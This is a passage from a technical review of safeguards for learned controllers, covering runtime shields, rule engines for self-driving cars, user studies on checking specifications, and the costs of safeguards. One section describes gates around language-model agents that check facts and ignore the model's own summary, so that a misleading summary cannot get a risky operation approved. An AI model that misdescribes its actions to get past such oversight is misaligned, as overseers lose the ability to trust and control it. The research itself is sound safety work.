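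The same rules can also block actions during operation. With a slightly wrong planner setting, blocking 12 decisions raised the average reward from 18.0 to 22.7. With a very wrong setting, the robot failed in 31 of 100 runs without blocking, and blocking 171 decisions raised the reward only from 0.7 to 1.6, which was not statistically significant. The rule covered only full speed, but the planner also made mistakes at lower speeds. The solver had also fitted the rule to the planner's bad decisions, which loosened it to accept an 82.8% probability of a clear path. The expert's 5% limit kept it from becoming even looser.

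### Gated trees around language-model agents

Behaviour trees can also wrap software agents. *Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds *gated behaviour trees* for language-model agents that repair programs or operate websites. Software generates each tree from logs of successful runs, and people can inspect it. Each node is a short piece of work, such as inspecting a failed test and opening the relevant file. The language model proposes a next step, the software matches the proposal to a branch of the tree, and the model carries out only that step.

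*Gates* check facts like the file path and the agent's recent operations before any risky operation, such as deleting a file or sending data over a network. They don't use the model's summary of what it is doing, so a misleading summary can't get an operation approved. Updates to the gates may never allow a situation that the system has recorded as unsafe and rejected.

The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 500 software repairs and 812 web tasks. A violation is any operation that breaks the test environment's safety rules.

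| | Repairs solved | Repairs with a violation | Web tasks solved | Web tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 34.6% | 2.8% | 19.7% | 3.4% |
| General gates only | 38.8% | 0.8% | 19.3% | 0.9% |
| Gates and full tree | 73.6% | 0.2% | 66.9% | 0.2% |

The gates account for most of the improvement in safety, and the tree for nearly all of the improvement in success. Violations on the repairs fell from 14 to 4 with the gates and then to 1 with the tree, but the drop from 4 to 1 is too small to be conclusive. The success figures depend on how the researchers built and tested the tree. In a second test, which held out a fifth of the tasks at a time, GPT-4o solved 63.1% of the repairs. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models solve far more of these tasks without help, so the tree would probably improve their success rates less.

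The tree guides the agent only on tasks it recognizes, which were 86% of the repairs and 78% of the web tasks. On the other repairs, the agent did no better with the tree than without it (32.9% in both cases), and only the general gates protected against unsafe operations.

### How the rules fail

The rules may not cover every situation. About 64% of the interventions in the 110-kilometre test happened in situations the car was not designed for, mostly involving things its software couldn't detect, such as animals, bicycles and heavy vehicles. In Bouchard and colleagues' worked example, the rule to drive at the speed limit applies unless a more cautious one overrides it, so a car with such rules keeps driving when it meets something no rule mentions. A designer could make the car stop unless a rule permits driving, but it would then stop often.

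Rules can also conflict. Bouchard and colleagues resolve conflicts by always choosing the most conservative manoeuvre, but the remaining 36% of interventions came from excessive caution. When the car couldn't tell whether another vehicle was parked or moving slowly, it sometimes waited at an intersection until the safety driver took over. A fixed ranking of manoeuvres can also be wrong, since an emergency stop is not the safest choice if a truck is following closely.

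Large rule sets are hard to check. The car's 330 manoeuvre rules form 54,285 pairs, any of which could conflict. Bouchard and colleagues also acknowledge that their program doesn't guarantee understandable rules. Li and colleagues warn that as their trees grow, matching proposals to the right branch becomes harder and the gates block harmless operations more often.

A human-readable condition can still depend on a neural network. In *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026), a robot uses a learned policy for each physical action, and a vision-language model compares images from before and after the action to check conditions such as "the strawberry is in the blender". The robot tries up to three times before calling staff. Suppose each attempt works 80% of the time, and the model always recognizes a success but mistakes 5% of failures for successes. If these errors are independent, the robot calls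 staff in 0.7% of cases and carries on without the strawberry in 1.2%. Most of the cases that end without the strawberry in the blender would therefore go unnoticed.

RuleFuser, a driving system in Patrikar's thesis, has a similar weakness. It blends a learned planner with a rule-based one and relies more on the rules when a scene looks unlike the training data. But a neural network judges how familiar the scene is, so if the network mistakes an unfamiliar street for a familiar one, RuleFuser gives the rules too little weight.

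The learned policy inside a leaf also remains opaque. *CABTO* distinguishes an action's intended effect from what its control policy does. A leaf called "pick up the cup" might pick up the cup but also knock over a bottle, and the tree would not represent the bottle. Tools such as *BehaVerify* (2026) can formally verify behaviour trees, but a proof about the whole machine also needs a reliable bound on what each learned leaf can do.

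### Guarantees and audit trails

A wrapper can guarantee safety only if it can stop the learned component in time and replace its command with one known to be safe from the machine's current state. The conditions it checks must also be accurate enough for the safety proof to hold. The wrappers in this section meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Wrapper | Power over the opaque component | What it guarantees |
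|---|---|---|
| Sprague and Ögren's tree | Replaces it | Safety and reaching the goal, if the proof's conditions hold |
| Li and colleagues' gates | Block risky operations | Recorded and rejected situations stay blocked, but new ones may not be |
| Mazzi and colleagues' rules, when blocking | Forbid certain actions | A limit on estimated risk for those actions, if the planner's probabilities are right |
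| Bouchard and colleagues' rule engine | Chooses the manoeuvre | The expert's choice in all 683 labelled scenes, but nothing about how the car carries it out |
| Patrikar's formula | Influences the search | Nothing |
| Mazzi and colleagues' rules, when flagging | None | Nothing |

Even without a guarantee, a wrapper can leave an audit trail, a record of which rules applied and what the machine did next. When the car's rule engine makes a bad decision, Bouchard and colleagues can trace it to the rules responsible and the labelled scenes behind them, or find that the rules were right and the perception software was wrong. If the rules were at fault, they add the scene with its correct label, and the program revises the rules until they reproduce every label again. The trail is less informative for a learned leaf. If the kitchen robot drops the strawberry three times, its log can record which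 policy ran and that every attempt failed, but an engineer still has to work out why.

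## Testing whether people can check a readable controller

Bouchard and colleagues traced bad decisions to particular rules, but they already knew which decisions were bad because the car had made them on the road. An assessor has to find such faults before the car drives. Both philosophies depend on people finding faults by reading, either in the controller or in the specification behind a proof. Researchers have rarely tested how well people can do this.

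### What a reader has to do

A reader may need to predict what a controller will do, find a fault in it, judge whether everything it allows is safe, or correct it. Simulatability concerns prediction and can mean either following a single decision or understanding the whole policy.

The faulty copy of the braking car's policy permits speed 3 from a gap of 6 instead of 7. Because the policy has only three thresholds, anyone can work out that a car at a gap of 6 and speed 3 will hold its speed. But to discover that the car then crashes, the reader also has to think of trying a gap of 6 and follow the car for three steps.

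Most researchers assume that trees are easier to read than networks, and some user studies support this. But *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites Zachary Lipton's argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. User studies are expensive, so the paper measures readability by machine instead.

### Following one decision

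In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree copied from a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. For each of four questions, participants read some numbers describing a state and had to work out which action the tree would output. The numbers came from a network that reduces the screen image to 16 features, none of which has a known meaning. The first test in the printed tree, for example, is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. A careful reader could answer every question correctly by following the tree, without knowing what was happening in the game.

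Qian and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro explain the tree's decisions in English. For one state, it wrote that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs, which only repeats the tree's comparisons. Their tree for a simulated lunar lander is much more useful because it tests physical quantities. In one case, it fires the main engine because the craft is descending and not rotating too far one way, a reason that someone who knows about landing could approve or dispute.

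Even then, someone who traces a printed tree perfectly could mispredict the full tree's actions. The paper prints its trees cut to three levels so that they fit on the page, but the reported game scores come from the full trees.

The participants also rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5, as in the similar study in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). These ratings are weak evidence about safety unless some participants see a faulty tree, because researchers otherwise can't tell whether people trust a good tree more than a faulty one.

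A decision tree with meaningful tests can help people predict a machine's behavior. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) showed 48 people recordings of a robot helping a human player build a house in the game Minecraft. The robot used two hand-designed trees with four leaves each, one to guess what the human was doing and the other to choose its own action. Participants saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the trees' current outputs, or the trees with the active branches highlighted. The researchers paused the recording every two minutes to ask questions.

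The phrase and the trees both improved people's understanding of how the robot made decisions, but only the trees made people significantly better at predicting what it would do next or what it would do if the situation changed.

In a second experiment, 30 people built the house together with the robot. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the trees didn't speed them up. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one, and they were slower with both trees on the screen than with one. Paleja and colleagues think the experts lost more time reading than they gained from knowing the robot's plans.

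The groups were small, and the researchers decided how to divide participants into novices and experts after seeing the data, so the difference between the groups needs to be replicated. That difference also matters more for an operator working alongside a machine than for an assessor with weeks to read. The visible trees didn't make either group faster. Participants overall still rated the robot with trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one with no explanation, so people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

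### Noticing a large mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works makes its mistakes easier to spot. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that added up amounts for either two or eight features, such as floor area. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

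As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. However, on ordinary apartments they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than other participants did, though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for this apartment was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the $350,000 was on their screens. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

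The likely reason is information overload. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

An assessor could apply both remedies to a car's decision tree by writing down what the car should do in a range of situations before reading the tree, and by using software to flag unusual situations. These experiments show that simulating a model and catching its errors are separate abilities, and that a change of presentation can improve one while harming the other. They tested members of the public on apartment prices, so they don't show how much either remedy would help an engineer.

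### Judging whether every plan is safe

Checking a specification is harder than following a tree because a specification usually allows many different plans, and all of them have to be safe. Suppose someone specifies that the braking car must never exceed speed 2 and must eventually reach a gap of 1:

$$\Box(v \le 2) \wedge \Diamond(g = 1)$$

A car at a gap of 3 that holds speed 2 satisfies the formula, but it reaches a gap of 1 still moving at speed 2 and can no longer avoid a crash. A reader may instead picture the car slowing down and parking, which also satisfies the formula.

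*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which 62 people checked signal temporal logic specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, who never moved. For each specification, participants decided whether every plan it allowed would win, whether some plan it allowed could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person answered 30 questions and earned more for correct answers.

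Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved them all without reading them would have scored about 50%.

The errors were also in the dangerous direction, since people were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Siu and colleagues also found signs of this bias in Greenman and colleagues' data on misunderstandings of temporal logic.

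Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Familiarity with formal methods was associated with somewhat higher scores, but the thirteen participants who had it were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

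The result for trees may not apply to trees used as policies. The trees in this experiment described constraints on a plan, while a policy tree picks one action in each state, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider and may well make it easier to check. But researchers often call specifications readable without testing the claim. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed interpretability for temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone except their own authors.

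### Making people show their work

In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. For each of ten specifications, their 55 participants judged whether it guaranteed that a robot would reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent.

Two of the three groups had to draw example paths before answering. They needed three winning paths that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it to call it invalid. In one of these groups, software rejected any path that violated the specification.

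| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The overall score was 65% ± 15%, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but any such benefit took nearly twice as long to achieve. The figures exclude eight people who gave up. The rise from 45% in the earlier experiment doesn't mean that people did much better, because this one offered two answers instead of three, so guessing would score 50%.

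Drawing paths may have failed to help because people can draw good examples without noticing that the specification also allows the robot to lose. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths didn't satisfy the specification. But when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to follow them but still approved the specification.

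One participant used a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would allow that. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases and recruiting lawyers or auditors, whose work involves finding loopholes. They also suggest that software could use the robustness score of signal temporal logic to find paths that barely satisfy the formula and show them to the reader.

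### Why proofs need readers too

These results also matter for proofs, because a proof can't show that its specification is right. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not errors in implementing them.

A proof does reduce the amount of reading. The braking car's policy has 48 entries, while its safety requirement, $\Box(g \ge 1)$, takes a few seconds to read. The formulas in the two experiments were longer, with 17 to 49 symbols in the first and 43 to 97 in the second. Errors did not increase significantly with formula length in either experiment, but neither included a formula as short as the car's requirement. People would probably do much better on a single clear condition.

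The experiments also left out automated checking, which real engineers have. A computer could have checked every specification against the goal of winning the game, because that goal is precise. The researchers chose a precise goal so that they would know the right answers. In practice, people have to judge the requirements that nobody has managed to state precisely, such as watching out for nearby cyclists, and Hurley and colleagues expect this to be at least as hard.

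Adding a second assessor would help less than it would if the two assessors' errors were independent. If each independently missed 35% of faulty specifications, only about 12% would get past both. But if both tend to stop at the first good plan, they will often miss the same faults.

### Correcting a readable controller

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people edit a machine's policy. Fifty participants played several rounds of Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and a computer-controlled cook prepare soups together. For some participants, a decision tree controlled the partner, and they could edit it between rounds. The tree checked facts such as what each cook was holding, then selected a whole task, such as fetching an onion.

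Teams that could edit the tree improved over the rounds and did better than teams that could only read it. So ordinary users can make useful corrections, at least when a tree uses concepts they recognize. However, people scored even higher with opaque networks as partners, because the networks were easier to train. All the learned partners did worse than a simple hand-written strategy of passing ingredients across the counter. In the researchers' own runs, two cooks using this strategy scored 408 points, compared with 306 for two who worked separately.

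A bad edit in this game means a few fewer soups, and the mistake shows up in the next round. In a car or an aircraft, an edit could introduce a fault that appears only in a rare situation, and any earlier proof about the tree would no longer apply. The study is better evidence for letting users adjust a controller's preferences than for letting them adjust its safety rules.

### Shields that explain themselves

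A shield is usually a large table of states and allowed actions, so it can be as hard to understand as the network it restricts. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn this table into three kinds of tree.

The first tree sorts states by risk. In a safe state the shield allows every action, and in a critical state it allows only some. In a dangerous state every action exceeds the risk limit, so the shield allows only the least risky one. A state is unsafe if the machine has already broken the requirement. For the braking car with perfect brakes, the categories would be:

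| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | gap 2 or more | gap 4 or more | gap 7 or more | gap 7 or more |
| Critical | gap 1 | gaps 1 to 3 | gaps 2 to 6 | gaps 4 to 6 |
| Dangerous | none | none | gap 1 | gaps 1 to 3 |

The second tree gives the allowed actions for one group of critical or dangerous states. For critical states at speed 2, it would need only one test, which is whether the gap is at least 4. If it is, the car may brake or hold its speed. Otherwise, it must brake.

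To explain why the shield blocks an action, the third tree lists what could follow if the machine then acted as safely as possible. If the car held speed 3 at a gap of 6, the tree would have a single branch, ending in a collision two steps later. When outcomes depend on chance, the program collects the most probable routes to a violation until their total probability exceeds the limit. In one test, the shield stopped an agent crossing slippery ice from moving north from one square because the listed routes to a hole had a total probability of 8%, above the limit of 7.5%.

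Unlike a tree distilled from a network, the first two trees match the shield in every state, so the shield's guarantee also holds for the trees people read. The table gives their sizes for four simulated motorways and an aircraft taxiing along a runway.

| Task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the risk tree | Average nodes per action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
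| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

For the largest shield, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, with just under 70 nodes for the risk tree and 36 for the average action tree. Either way, the trees are far smaller than the original 232,216 entries, and the risk tree took under 20 seconds to compute.

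The benefit is greatest for someone asking about one situation, such as an operator who wants to know why the car won't change lanes. An assessor checking the whole shield has to read every action tree. A risk tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and if a dozen of them need an action tree of average size, the trees together have more nodes than the single tree, which has 555.

The number of nodes also understates how much work it takes to check a tree. The trees are small partly because designers supplied tests that each put a calculation into one node, such as how much distance would remain if the car braked now. Rieder and colleagues say that another such test would make the largest risk tree much smaller, but that designing it takes detailed knowledge of the task. The trees explain only the shield, not why the network chooses a particular action when the shield allows several.

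Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study for future work. In the Minecraft experiment, trees with even four leaves were too much for people to benefit from while they worked, so an operator may struggle with a tree that has 29 leaves.

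## Measuring the cost in scale and performance

An assessor can measure most costs of safe control more easily than readability. Six are worth measuring for any method:

- *Design-time computation* is the work of building and checking the controller. Nilsson and colleagues' grid for cruise control took 70 hours to build with only three variables, and a designer may have to repeat such work whenever the machine changes.
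- *Model size* is the number of states or variables the method can handle. The models in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranged from 81 states for a small grid to about 100,000 for Pacman.
- *Delay per decision* is the time the safeguard adds before the machine acts. The slowest decisions matter more than the average, and the test should run on the machine's own computer.
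- *Overrule rate* is the share of decisions in which the safeguard changes the command.
- *Reward lost* is the difference in task reward with and without the safeguard.
- *Violations remaining* means both the violations that occur in tests and the number that the guarantee permits.

A stricter safety requirement can make the delay unworkable. Some safeguards simulate a backup manoeuvre many times before each decision. To show with confidence $1-\delta$ that it fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, they need about

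$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

simulations without a failure. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, this gives the 459 clean runs behind Curcio and colleagues' certificate. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001%, it gives about 460,000 simulations for every decision. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, puts the number at 46,000, which is the result for 0.01%, but either would be far too slow. Goodall's own shield calculates the uncertainty of the manoeuvre directly from a learned model and needs no sampling.

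A guarantee can also permit far more violations than tests find. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall's shield allowed a risk of 0.01% per decision. Over 1,000 decisions this adds up to 10%, so the shield guaranteed only a 90% probability that the robot would stay safe. In the final tests, the robot stayed safe throughout.

All these measurements should cover bad conditions as well as good ones. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) assesses monitors for learned flight controllers by safety compliance, mission success and computing overhead, using simulated aircraft that follow waypoints under normal and disturbed conditions. A monitor that rarely intervenes in calm air may barely affect performance there but reduce it greatly in a storm.

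### Why reward alone misleads

One of Goodall's tasks was to drive along a road to a target without breaking a speed limit. Five methods earned average rewards between 22.7 and 23.0. Three always obeyed the limit, one obeyed it 97.4% of the time, and one never did. On a task with an obstacle, the method with the highest reward (34.2) was again never safe, while Goodall's shielded policy earned 22.9 and was always safe.

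More training doesn't necessarily make a learned policy safe. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava and penalized it for slipping in. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

A shielded robot can earn a good reward and have a perfect safety record even when its learned policy is useless. Hopper gives one point for each step the robot stays upright, plus a reward for moving forward. Goodall's shielded robot scored exactly 1,000 in 1,000 steps because the shield intervened at every step and the backup controller held the robot upright, so the learned policy never controlled it. This problem is visible in the overrule rate, but not in the reward or the violation count.

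The overrule rate does not measure whether interventions help. *RAYA* (2026) reports real flights of a small drone in wind, either with a 3-gram weight attached or with one motor weakened by 40%. A barrier-function filter became active but failed in all ten flights. With the weakened motor, it delayed the failure from about 5 seconds to 15 on average. The paper's own recovery method completed all ten of its flights, five in each condition. At 95% confidence, five successes in five flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

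An intervention can also prevent an accident but ruin the mission. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) measures this with a *lost-success rate*, which counts missions that would have succeeded without the override. When a supervisor took over in response to traffic, the rate was about 0.47 for an ordinary learned policy with memory. Policies designed to handle interruptions mostly did better, with the best at about 0.24. When a human operator intervened once per flight, these policies lowered the rate from about 0.65 to between 0.21 and 0.25. Some of the missions lost to a safeguard therefore fail because the policy can't continue properly after it gets control back.

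Safeguards can also improve performance, especially when the learned policy is poor. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed one of its missions in 7 of 36 attempts without a shield and in 19 or 20 with one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a driving command is consistent with the whole mission, not just whether it avoids an immediate hazard. When faults were deliberately added to the missions, the monitor raised a learned controller's success rate from 28% to 75%. The test had only 36 runs per method, but the improvement is too large to be chance. Neither result is good evidence of how much a safeguard reduces the performance of a policy that already works well.

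### How a conservative safe set costs performance

Reachability analysis overestimates where a machine could go next. As Walter, Markgraf and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the analysis therefore cannot prove that some safe actions are safe, and the machine cannot use them.

If the designer's model is too pessimistic, the shield can prevent the system from ever completing its task. With perfect brakes and the exact safe set, the braking car can park in six steps from a gap of 12 at speed 3. Suppose the brakes are perfect, but the designer models them as failing 10% of the time and gives the shield a 5% risk limit. The car now slows down earlier and stops at a gap of 2 after seven steps. It avoids collisions but can never park, because the shield calculates a 10% risk of a crash in the last cell and keeps the car out.

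The backup controller matters as much as the model. Goodall's Hopper had a simple linear backup that could provably stabilize the robot only in a small region around its upright position. Any hop would have taken the robot out of that region, so the shield never let the learned policy act. Goodall suggests that better backup controllers, possibly learned ones, could enlarge the region.

The performance lost to a safeguard also depends on when the designer adds it. Walter and colleagues warn that a policy trained without one may come to rely on unsafe states. If a safeguard added later blocks those states, the policy may perform badly or fail because it never learned another way to do the task. An assessor who measures the reward lost by adding a shield to a finished policy may therefore overestimate the loss for a policy trained with the shield.

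### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) was the first systematic comparison of safeguards for reinforcement learning. It compared three methods. *Masking* lets the policy choose only from safe actions, as a pre-shield does. *Replacing* substitutes some other safe action when the policy chooses an unsafe one, and *projecting* substitutes the closest safe action, like the smallest-correction filter.

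The tests used a pendulum with two state variables and a simulated quadrotor with six. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same safe set, so differences in reward came from how they changed the actions. The team trained five learning algorithms ten times each. Every safeguarded agent stayed safe throughout training, while agents without safeguards still violated safety constraints after they stopped improving.

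Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the highest average reward on the quadrotor. Projecting did worse partly because it leaves the quadrotor at the edge of its safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback. Replacing is simpler because it needs only one safe action, not the whole set of safe actions.

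Penalizing the agent whenever the safeguard intervened improved results both when the safeguard replaced unsafe actions and when it projected them onto safe ones. With this penalty, the safeguarded agents earned more reward than the average unsafeguarded agent. These results support Phan and colleagues' finding that penalties teach a policy to avoid needing its backup. Training the agent as if it had chosen the corrected action, as Könighofer and colleagues recommend, helped projection but harmed replacement.

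Krasowski and colleagues also found that replacing had the lowest overrule rate, but the figure for masking isn't comparable. A masked agent never chooses an unsafe action, so there is nothing to overrule. For masking, they instead compared the volume of the safe action set during a run with its volume when the quadrotor is hovering at its target.

A later paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), explains why projecting can slow learning and how to fix it. It analyses *action aliasing*, in which a filter turns many unsafe commands into the same safe one. For the vehicle whose filter allows at most 10 metres per second at a spare gap of 20 metres, requests for 11 and 40 metres per second both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the learning program can't learn from the reward that 11 was nearly right.

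The effect depends on how the designer connects the filter to the learning program. If the program treats the filter as part of the machine, it has to discover from experience that all these requests work equally well. If it treats the filter as part of the policy, it calculates how a small change in the requested speed $u_{\text{des}}$ would change the actual speed $u$. Above the limit, the answer is

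$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial u_{\text{des}}} = 0$$

so the program gets no signal to adjust the request. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm in this second arrangement. A penalty proportional to the correction restores the missing information, because a request for 11 is then 1 over the limit and a request for 40 is 30 over. With suitable remedies, treating the filter as part of the policy matched or beat the alternative in a range of tasks.

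Walter and colleagues had already adapted two safeguards to a faster kind of training that calculates the effect of each action directly from the simulator's equations. On three control tasks, safeguarded training matched or outperformed unsafeguarded training. These results weaken the case against projecting. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the 2022 benchmark for the claim that replacing performs best, but I wouldn't choose a safeguard for an aircraft based on results from a six-variable quadrotor.

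### Rewards on larger machines

The evidence from larger machines is less encouraging. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compared a safety filter with a policy that learned the task and safety together. The filter was trained in advance without knowledge of the task and took over near the edge of the safe set. The joint policy has no filter. During training, the program limits the estimated value $Q$ of each action by its safety value $Q_{\text{safe}}$, which measures how far the machine will stay from danger:

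$$Q(s,a) \approx \min\big\{\,r + V(s'),\; Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\,\big\}$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $V(s')$ is the expected value of the next state. An action that has a high immediate reward but leads toward danger therefore gets a low value. The researchers tested both approaches on 11 simulated tasks while an adversary disturbed the machine. The table gives average rewards and violation costs for five of these tasks.

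| Task | Reward, filter | Reward, joint policy | Violations, filter | Violations, joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 999 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper | 1,170 | 3,267 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Two-legged walker | 973 | 2,870 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot with speed limit | 633 | 941 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker with speed limit | 547 | 1,842 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The filter didn't lower the score on the pendulum, but on the median task it scored only 55% as much as the joint policy. Its Hopper score is close to the 1,000 points the robot can get by standing still, so the robot probably didn't hop much. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* cites a score of 2,200 for an ordinary Hopper network without any safeguard, but that figure comes from a different experiment without the adversary, so it gives only a rough idea of the loss.

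Rao and colleagues designed the joint policy, and a stronger filter might have done better. Their theory guarantees safety only for finite models with exact values. The neural networks in these tests approximate those values, so neither approach had a strict guarantee. A designer who needs one therefore can't choose the joint policy on its higher reward alone.

Other measurements show smaller losses. *ProSh* (2025) reports that its probabilistic shield kept three simulated robots within their safety limits after at most a short initial period. One of these robots, a car driving in a circle, earned less reward with the shield than with two standard methods that were less safe. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that a shield that adapts to changes in the machine kept rewards competitive and intervened only moderately often.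 *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) tested a shield on the much simpler task of driving a car up a hill. The shield helped one learning algorithm reach the goal more often and made another slightly less successful. The performance loss seems to depend more on whether the designer can find a large safe set for the machine than on the number of variables alone.

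### What readability costs

A different problem with distilled policies is that they may be too simple to do what their teachers do. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 policies to measure this. The policies came from 15 classes: linear formulas, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small neural network. About 35,000 of the policies were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for Atari games.

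Kohler and colleagues scored readability by machine, using the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the work of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. A tree can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because each decision uses only one path through it. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation after another. Without this step, policies of very different sizes in the same class took almost the same time, because optimized software hid the difference.

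On simple control tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched their teachers. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, although some small policies solved Pong and a running-robot task. None solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 variables compared with Pong's 20. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to choose an action. The standard for solving a task was fairly lenient, since the team lowered some of the usual thresholds, including the one for the Hopper robot from 3,800 to 2,000.

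Making policies more readable didn't always reduce their reward. Policies for a simulated lunar lander could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, only sufficiently simple policies solved the game, perhaps because a simple policy is less likely to copy irrelevant details. The class of policy with the best combination of reward and readability varied by task. It was a small neural network for the lander and a tree for Pong.

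These averages can hide the moments that matter. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) gives the example of a trading policy. Buying or not buying makes little difference most of the time, but most of the profit depends on a few large price changes. The paper's method therefore gives more weight to the most important decisions when fitting the copy, here a linear formula, as VIPER does. It can also learn from old recordings, which VIPER and DAgger cannot do, and this helps when the expert is no longer available.

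Kohler and colleagues also measured how long it takes to verify the small neural networks. They generated 500 random questions per task, such as whether any state within certain limits leads to an action within certain limits, and timed the proofs that no such state exists. Verification time grew exponentially as the networks became less readable by either measure. The team left out trees because verifying them requires different software, so the results don't show whether trees are easier to verify than networks. Random questions may be easier or harder than the ones a safety engineer would ask.

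The proxies have a more basic problem, which is that computers and people find different things difficult. One of the linear policies, for a car on a hill, calculates three formulas such as

$$0.969\,x - 30.830\,v + 0.575$$

from the car's position $x$ and speed $v$, and picks the action with the highest result. A computer multiplies almost as fast as it compares two numbers, but a person doesn't. The proxies also ignore what the numbers mean. The tree in Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study would get the same score if "feature 13" were the distance to the nearest ghost, though it would be far easier to check. Time and size are useful for rejecting policies that are obviously too large to read, but a good score doesn't show that an assessor will find the faults.

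### The methods compared

The performance costs in this table come from different tasks and can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | What limits its scale | Typical performance cost | What is left unguaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
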